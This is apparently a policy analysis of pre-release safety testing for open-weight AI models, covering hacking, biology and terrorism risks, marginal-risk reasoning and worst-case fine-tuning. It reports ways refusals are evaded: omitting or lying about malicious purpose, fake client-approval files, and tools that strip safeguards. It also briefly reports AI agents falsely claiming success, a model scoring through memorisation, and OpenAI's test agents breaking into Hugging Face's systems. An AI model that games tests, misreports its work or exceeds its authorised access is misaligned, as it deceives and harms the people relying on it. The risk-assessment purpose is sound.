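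Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

### From tests to real systems

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed, since a true rate of 1% or 40% could produce the same result. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the goal. On a real network, a model that needs many attempts may get caught before one succeeds.

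In one test, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, put flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no correct version to compare with, so a high score on this kind of test probably overstates how many new flaws the model would find.

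Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 attack scenarios in which it had to move through a simulated network one stage at a time. Memory is less of a problem for these scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did best on short, self-contained tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical. Some recent models are less capable than GLM-5.3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model as a capable assistant for attacks that follow known patterns, but says it couldn't carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish.

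The tests can also understate how dangerous a model is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Most tests leave the model to work alone, while a real attacker can help it. When Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

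In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known browser flaws to combine them into a working exploit. The model ran for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The people involved were professional security researchers, so the experiment is better evidence that the model saves experts time than that it turns beginners into experts. No controlled trial seems to have settled how much open-weight models help either group with hacking.

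### Refusals that depend on the wording

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. On hacking, the comparison with Opus is less certain than the one with GPT-5.5, because Opus refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

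In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits for ten ExploitBench flaws without saying that the purpose was malicious. Security professionals build exploits to test their clients' systems, so a model that always refused would be useless to them. An attacker therefore only has to leave out the malicious purpose, or lie about it, to avoid a refusal.

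CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it tried only prompts. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 itself to weaken its refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

### Attacks on real organisations

In August and September 2026, a group of Chinese-speaking attackers used AI agents against at least 19 organisations and broke into or took data from ten of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes the investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers used Cairn, a free program meant for authorised security testing. The operator entered a target and a goal, often just a domain name and one line of text. A model then repeatedly chose an action, carried it out and recorded the result.

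Thirteen of the 25 operations ran on GLM-5.2, and the other twelve ran on two versions of DeepSeek V4. Every operation included a file with a statement that the client had approved the work, and none of the models refused. CAISI had measured this weakness in July.

Some of the attacks did considerable damage. At an American teachers' union, the attackers accessed more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, they obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document that members were voting on.

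The evidence that open-weight models ran the operations is strong here, because Unit 42 could tell which model ran each one. The attackers' identity is less certain. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attacks were intelligence gathering connected to China and thinks that one person or a small team ran all of them.

The case also comes closest to showing uplift to real attackers. The flaws were old and familiar, such as weak passwords and missing login checks, and Unit 42 thinks AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. Working hours used to limit how many targets one attacker could handle, but here 19 were attacked in two weeks, perhaps by one person. People still did some of the work, such as collecting shared passwords and the addresses of remote-access systems for one target before the model started.

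Other cases are weaker evidence. In *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Malbear Labs found that an agent running on a DeepSeek model spent two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company. But there is no sign that anyone checked the agent's claims of success with the victim, and AI agents sometimes falsely report success.

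A larger series of attacks involves ARTEX, another free program for running AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026. The FBI cited thefts of roughly 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on a backup service that gave intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

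The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the attackers' copies of ARTEX, because they were capable, fairly cheap and showed no resistance to requests described as security testing. Its alert supports the claim that attackers generally prefer open-weight models. But ARTEX can also use closed models, so the alert doesn't establish that an open-weight model was used in the Korean thefts or the attack on the backup service.

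Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use. By AISI's figures, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress, but an attacker with a long list of poorly defended targets may not need a better model.

It is less clear that publishing the weights caused any of this harm. ARTEX connects to companies that host models, and Amazon found that some ARTEX users accessed those models with stolen keys. It is also unclear whether the Cairn attackers ran their own copies or used a hosted service. If they used Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services, the same attacks would have been possible with the weights kept private. The two companies could also have noticed the attacks and closed the accounts, but closing accounts is much less effective once the weights are public.

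Defenders use these models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital takes longer.

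*Beam Model Technical Report* distinguishes between an attack on critical infrastructure that causes deaths or catastrophic losses and a gradual shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. The known cases look like the gradual shift. The theft of a million records is still serious harm, so the condition that a release may do such harm is met for cyberattack. The evidence that an open-weight model could carry out a catastrophic attack is much weaker. The tests that come closest to showing this leave out active defenders, and the real attacks succeeded mostly against organisations with basic security failings.

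### Biological weapons

AISI warns that its hacking results don't measure other abilities. This matters for biology because hacking is done on computers, so a test can resemble the real activity, whereas a biology test usually asks for written answers about work that someone would have to do by hand.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the main testing methods. Testers give the model questions or longer tasks, ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial that compares people with and without access to it. For one question set, VCT, virologists with doctorates wrote 322 questions about the practical know-how needed in a virology laboratory. The paper considers the whole field methodologically immature, partly because testers often publish few details. They may have good reasons to keep dangerous details private, but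 others then can't check the results.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025 the best models did better than experts with doctorates on written tests of answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. If open-weight models trail the best models in biology by the four to eight months that they do in general, they reached that level by August 2026 at the latest. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on biology tasks, which suggests that the lag is roughly the same there.

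GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were right. The concern extends to models from other companies and countries. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) could not rule out that most of the models it assessed had reached its intermediate "yellow" level for biological and chemical risk.

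Trials with people have had more mixed results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites one in which participants with access to a model were about four times as accurate as those without. However, accuracy measures people's answers, and someone who answers correctly can still contaminate a lab sample.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

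With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had at most about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If AI had quadrupled the success rate, as it did the accuracy of answers in the other trial, the chance would have been about nine in ten. So the result is good evidence that the models didn't transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but they could still have helped to a lesser degree.

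It also leaves two gaps. The participants used models from mid-2025, about a year before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. They were also novices, and people with laboratory training are more worrying because they could get more use out of a model that writes good protocols and diagnoses failed experiments. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed had such training, and they evidently found a closed model useful enough to go to some trouble to reach it.

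No biological attack is known to have involved an open-weight model. This is only mildly reassuring, because private use is hard to detect and the most capable open-weight models are only months old.

Whether biology meets the condition of serious possible harm depends on how much certainty one demands. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model makes a successful biological attack more likely. But the argument for research first required only that nobody knows how large the effects will be and that they may be very harmful. Biology meets that weaker standard. A disease that spreads between people could kill more people than any of the cyberattacks described here, and a model could plausibly contribute by helping a trained person past a step that would otherwise have stopped them. The concern in biology is therefore based on uncertainty about a very large harm, whereas in cybersecurity the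 harm has already begun.

### Bombs and other terrorist attacks

Most terrorist attacks need no biology and very little computing. There is little evidence about how much open-weight models help people make bombs and other conventional weapons. Mindgard's test of Kimi K2.6 shows that the model's refusals can fail, but it doesn't show whether the model's instructions for bombs and nerve agents work, whether they are better than what already circulates online, or whether an untrained person could follow them. Counter-terrorism benchmarks, such as the one the journal *CTC Sentinel* published in July 2026, have a similar limit because they score a model's output without testing what a person can do with it.

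A would-be bomber also has to get the materials, avoid the police and be willing to kill, and a chatbot's instructions help with only some of this. A single attack can kill dozens of people, so the possible harm is serious, but we lack evidence that an open-weight model would make such attacks more frequent or more deadly. Nerve agents are a harder case because making them takes rare skills that good advice might partly replace, but the evidence on them is even thinner than in biology. On current evidence, conventional terrorism adds little to the case for testing a model before release, and a developer with limited time would do better to spend it testing for hacking and biology risks.

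## Does testing matter if similar models are already available?

A developer can accept that its model might help with hacking or biology and still object that testing it would prevent nothing, because criminals could use an equally capable model that is already public or wait for one that a rival is about to publish. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were already Chinese and open-weight.

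### What a rival release does to the value of a test

The earlier formula assumed that withholding a dangerous model avoids all its harm and gives up all its benefit. Let q be the probability that an equivalent model appears anyway, at about the same time, and supplies both. Withholding the model then makes a difference only with probability 1 − q. In the original example, catching dangerous models was worth 147 and false alarms cost 9.5, which leaves 137.5 before the test's own cost of 5. The gain from testing becomes:

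(1 − q) × 137.5 − 5

The gain from testing is 132.5 if no equivalent model appears, 63.75 if the probability of one appearing (q) is 50%, and 8.75 if q is 90%. It reaches zero at about 96%, so the test is worth its cost unless a rival release is almost certain. The threshold is lower when less is at stake, falling to about 85% in the case where detection and recall avert 70% of the harm.

A developer with many rivals may face a q this high. If seven other companies each have an independent 30% chance of publishing an equivalent model, the chance that at least one does (q) is 92%. If each has a 38% chance, q is just over 96%.

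But suppose all eight companies are certain to publish. Each can then truthfully claim that its own release changes nothing, although together they cause all the harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Precautions at one mine wouldn't have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

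### Marginal risk in six steps

The objection is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it and applied them to the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. The last column of the table adds evidence from 2026.

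| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in software | The same actors can also have a model exploit the flaws |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools, including programs that feed software unusual input until it fails | Attackers also have every open-weight model published so far |
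| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use several layers of security, run the same tools and pay outsiders who report flaws | Many organisations still have weak passwords and missing login checks |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Attackers ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 against 19 organisations |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could improve | Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems | Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on it |
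| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | The best closed models are still months ahead, but many defenders don't use them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk of this kind. That is no longer true of open models as a group. It is harder to say how much GLM-5.3 added to GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 did better in Anthropic's tests, so it added some ability. But the attackers in the fourth row evidently didn't need it, since they exploited familiar flaws with older models even though GLM-5.3 was public for at least part of that time.

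The framework doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found that open image models added considerable risk, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible and a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using earlier AI methods. The risk grew because people without expertise could use versions of the open models fine-tuned to depict a specific person, often on a laptop or phone.

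A developer can't decide whether to release a model from these six steps alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps don't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A baseline that moves

The second step depends on which existing models the developer counts. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The second baseline rises as riskier models are released, so every new model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

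Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the yearly harm from misuse by no more than 5% above its level at the time. Twenty releases that each added the full 5% would multiply the harm by about 2.7. Eight companies that each published two or three models a year would reach twenty releases in about a year. A limit fixed at 50% above the original level would stop the ninth release.

European transport regulation also requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature safety-critical industries mostly judge risk against a stable baseline. In AI, by contrast, an untested model can become part of the baseline the day after its release. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed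 more passengers.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects especially to using earlier open-weight releases as the baseline for judging a new one, which it calls a slippery slope. A provider can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a closed model, but a published model remains part of it.

Once earlier releases have reached the limit on permitted harm, a fixed baseline would block even an exact copy of a public model, although blocking it would prevent no harm. Developers therefore need to compare a new model both with existing models, to see how much harm its release would add, and with the fixed baseline, to see whether the total has grown too large. Better defences can also reduce the total, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that they could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

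An untested release can also weaken safeguards at other developers. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six large developers' safety policies allowed comparisons with competitors' models. OpenAI's policy let it reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Without such conditions, every developer could lower its safeguards to match those of the least responsible company.

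### When equal ability means unequal risk

Two models with the same test scores can differ in how many people can misuse them. Suppose each misuser of an existing model causes harm of 100, but only five willing misusers can afford to run it. A new model is no more capable but runs on cheaper hardware, so fifty can afford it. The 45 additional misusers cause additional harm of 4,500. If the new model's benefit is still 100, testing it is worth 117.5, nearly as much as if the older model didn't exist.

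Williams and colleagues argue that a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if criminals know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths. For example, an attacker might use a cheap model to scan thousands of targets and a better one to break into the few that look promising.

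A closed model of equal ability isn't a full equivalent either, because its provider can monitor requests and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that a developer should check how well those safeguards work before assuming that a closed release is safe. The first company to publish the weights of a model at a given level of ability can argue only that an open equivalent is coming, since none exists yet.

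### What a delay is worth

Even if a rival is expected to publish soon, there may be a delay before it does. Suppose an equivalent model is certain to appear, but not until six months after the developer could have published its own. Withholding a model that fails the test then postpones the harm, and the world loses a tenth of the benefit during the delay.

If defenders use those six months to prevent 10% of the harm, testing has a net benefit of 8.75. They need to prevent only about 4% for testing to break even. If they do nothing, testing results in a net loss of 6.25.

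Z.ai used a delay of this kind. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, vetted security partners examined the model first, other users got access later, and Z.ai published the weights last. It is hard to know how much harm this prevented, because there is no record of attacks that didn't happen.

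Delaying a release by a few months helps more against hacking than against a new pathogen, because defenders can fix software much faster. The delay can also hurt defenders, who sometimes use open-weight models themselves. Hugging Face turned to one in July because the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

### Does testing have to be international?

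*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A national testing rule therefore helps only to the extent that it lowers q.

With seven rivals that each have a 30% chance of publishing an equivalent, the gain from testing is only 6.3. If a rule cuts that chance to 5% for six of them, the gain rises to about 66, even though the seventh ignores the rule. But if the seventh has a 95% chance of publishing, the gain falls almost to zero. A testing rule can therefore leave out some companies, as long as it covers the ones most determined to publish.

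Most companies likely to publish similar models are probably Chinese. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* estimated earlier in 2026, before Meta and Amazon published their latest models, that Chinese companies supplied practically all up-to-date open language models. A Chinese rule alone would cover most of the likely publishers, but an American rule alone would not.

An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a test that takes a few weeks. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. An essay in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China won't.

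Recent events in China cast doubt on that assumption. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that on 17 July, a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. In the same speech, he warned about AI's advance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a government with several positions. The planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release open models.

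In October, the Commerce Ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", first in hacking and soon in biology.

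These steps may not amount to safety testing. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that motive might keep a dangerous model from foreigners without checking whether it is safe at home. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models. The American programme also has a gap, since the White House exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing in August, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

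Countries would also have to share their results. Suppose eight companies have equally dangerous models, and each runs an independent test that catches 60% of dangerous models. If each company relies on its own result, the chance that all eight withhold their models is under 2%. If they pool their results and all withhold their models when at least four tests flag danger, the chance rises to 83%. If the models were safe and each test had a 10% false-alarm rate, this rule would wrongly stop the releases about 0.5% of the time. Real tests share some mistakes, so pooling would help less than these figures suggest.

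### What chip and export controls can do

Controls on advanced processors apply before a model exists. If they slow a rival's training, they lower q or lengthen the delay. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that American controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models, partly because developers can train and run models more efficiently. Companies may also evade the controls. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

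Controls on the models themselves are much weaker once the weights are public, though Khawam argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. A licence rule that applied before publication would require developers to check who their users are. Just Security objects that this would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. An American rule also wouldn't apply to a model that a Chinese company publishes from China. Chip controls can therefore provide time for testing and defence, but they can't replace either.

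### When the objection succeeds

Most open-weight releases don't need full safety testing, because similar models are already available. If a small model can do no more than several public models that run on the same hardware and are just as easy to alter, a full set of tests would prevent almost no harm. Its developer needs only a short comparison to confirm that the models are about equally capable at hacking and biology tasks.

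Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models that match them would get standard tests, and models well below them would get a simplified check. This is a sensible way to save effort, but closed models are the wrong comparison for misuse. GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American models at hacking but seems to have been better at building exploits than any earlier open-weight model. The objection that similar models were already available therefore failed for GLM-5.3, regardless of what closed models could already do.

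The objection is harder to judge for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger and very capable open-weight model, had come out about a month earlier, so Ergo may have added little. But Ergo needs fewer processors, so more people can run it. To show that testing Ergo was unnecessary, Amazon would have to compare the two models on harmful tasks and count the people who can afford to run Ergo but not Kimi.

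## What can tests before release show?

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but it can't test every version that other people will make by removing the model's refusals, training it further or connecting it to tools that don't exist yet. OpenAI tried to account for such changes when it tested gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab did something similar with Inkling in 2026. Both companies decided that publishing was acceptable. How well their tests support those decisions depends on which versions they tested, what they compared them with, and who judged the results.

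### What a test of the shipped model misses

Suppose a model answers only 2% of a set of dangerous questions correctly because it refuses nearly all of them. A user who trained the refusals away might get 60%, and a user who also gave the model a web browser might get 65%. An attacker cares about the best score that any version of the model, altered or not, can reach. The shipped version's score is only a lower bound on that.

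In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-oss for long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The version with its safeguards scored about 0% because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it further, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Even the results of a refusal test depend on how the testers word their requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that nine models all score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which uses more elaborate harmful requests, the scores range from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. A developer that reported only the StrongREJECT scores would make all nine models look about equally safe.

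Neither score applies to altered copies, which are easy to make. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes Heretic, a free program for removing refusals. Reporters used it to alter Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer that tests only the released version may therefore be testing a model that misusers replace with an altered copy on the first day.

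### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models before and after removing their safeguards. In one experiment, they trained each model on 51 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, which was about 55% for the smallest model (one billion parameters) and about 85% for the largest (405 billion). The safety training had taught the models not to give out this information but had not removed it, and the larger models contained more of it.

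This is why the gap between guarded and unguarded ability grows with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues use a score that combines accuracy and compliance. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 4% of requests, they would score 0.02 and 0.03. If both complied with 90%, they would score 0.50 and 0.77. A developer that tested only the guarded versions would see almost no difference between the two models.

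Test results also depend on how the tester removes a model's refusals. Fine-tuning made the models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A second method, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and deletes it from the weights, needs no training and did almost no damage. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that an attacker has to accept a worse model.

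The study covers only two model families, both with fairly ordinary safety training. The gap might be smaller for a model that never learned the dangerous material, since removing its refusals would expose less.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish gpt-oss in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests. The company published the model on 5 August.

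OpenAI's study used a worst-case fine-tuning test, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning. The developer plays the attacker and trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using the same training methods it uses for its reasoning models.

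The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. They measured the result with four tests.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
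| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with three other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
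| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in 52 unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

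Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and using the browser. An attacker could do either for far less than a million dollars, so the biology results also apply to attackers with smaller budgets. The expensive part of the training is still useful for checking what a rich attacker could do.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Its score on those puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

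Fine-tuning helped less with hacking partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. The model's failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Other ways of training and running the model added no more than four percentage points.

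An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but defenders of a live network would probably notice them.

### How the results entered the decision to release

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. It found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. The fairest comparison was between models without a browser, and there another open model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

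Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models as released. This makes the added risk look larger than it was, because an attacker could have fine-tuned the rivals too. OpenAI's conclusion about added risk is therefore more convincing.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence. It shows that gpt-oss was safe to publish only if a model with o3's abilities would also have been safe to publish, and OpenAI had judged o3 as a closed model that it could monitor and withdraw. o3 was also only slightly below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. Less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every one of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so whether a model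 was High depended heavily on that test.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. According to the company, neither was the most capable model at the frontier, so the decision to release them depended mainly on whether they would add materially to the risk from open-weight models already available. The company also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

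Its internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the model could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model uses tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Both models performed about as well as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

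Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable people. Apollo Research tested for deception, sabotage and awareness of being tested. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues studied the safety gap, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI's tests are the most relevant to misuse by people who download the weights.

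Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, and tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

The model card gives outsiders little evidence to check this. It includes refusal scores, but no scores for dangerous biology or hacking tasks and none for the altered versions. Its general results offer some indirect support. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, which was already public, scored 82.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Inkling scored 87.2% and Kimi K2.6 scored 91.1%. It would be surprising if Inkling were much more dangerous than models that beat it on both tests.

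Inkling-Small needed its own comparison because more people can afford to run it privately. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives it 40 points on a general index of ability, against 41 for Inkling, though its compressed version can run on one Nvidia B300 processor instead of four. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of almost the same size, also scored 40. The company's conclusion is therefore plausible for the small model too, judging by general ability alone.

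### Later tools and training

A worst-case test gives a better estimate than a test of the shipped model, but the result is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and they acknowledge that dividing a job among several copies of a model could get better results. They had few examples of some skills, and none of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

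Better tools can make a model much more likely to complete a task without any change to its weights. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the model has a 90% chance of completing each one. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If better tools raise the chance per step to 97%, it succeeds about 38% of the time. A developer that tested the model only with the original tools would have underestimated what it could later do, even though the test was accurate for those tools.

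Someone can also teach the model new skills after release, for instance by training it on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless programming and security answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. OpenAI sells the stronger models and has a commercial reason to discourage copying, but the technique is common and the concern is reasonable. The developer of an open-weight model can't know in 2026 which stronger models will be available to train it in 2028.

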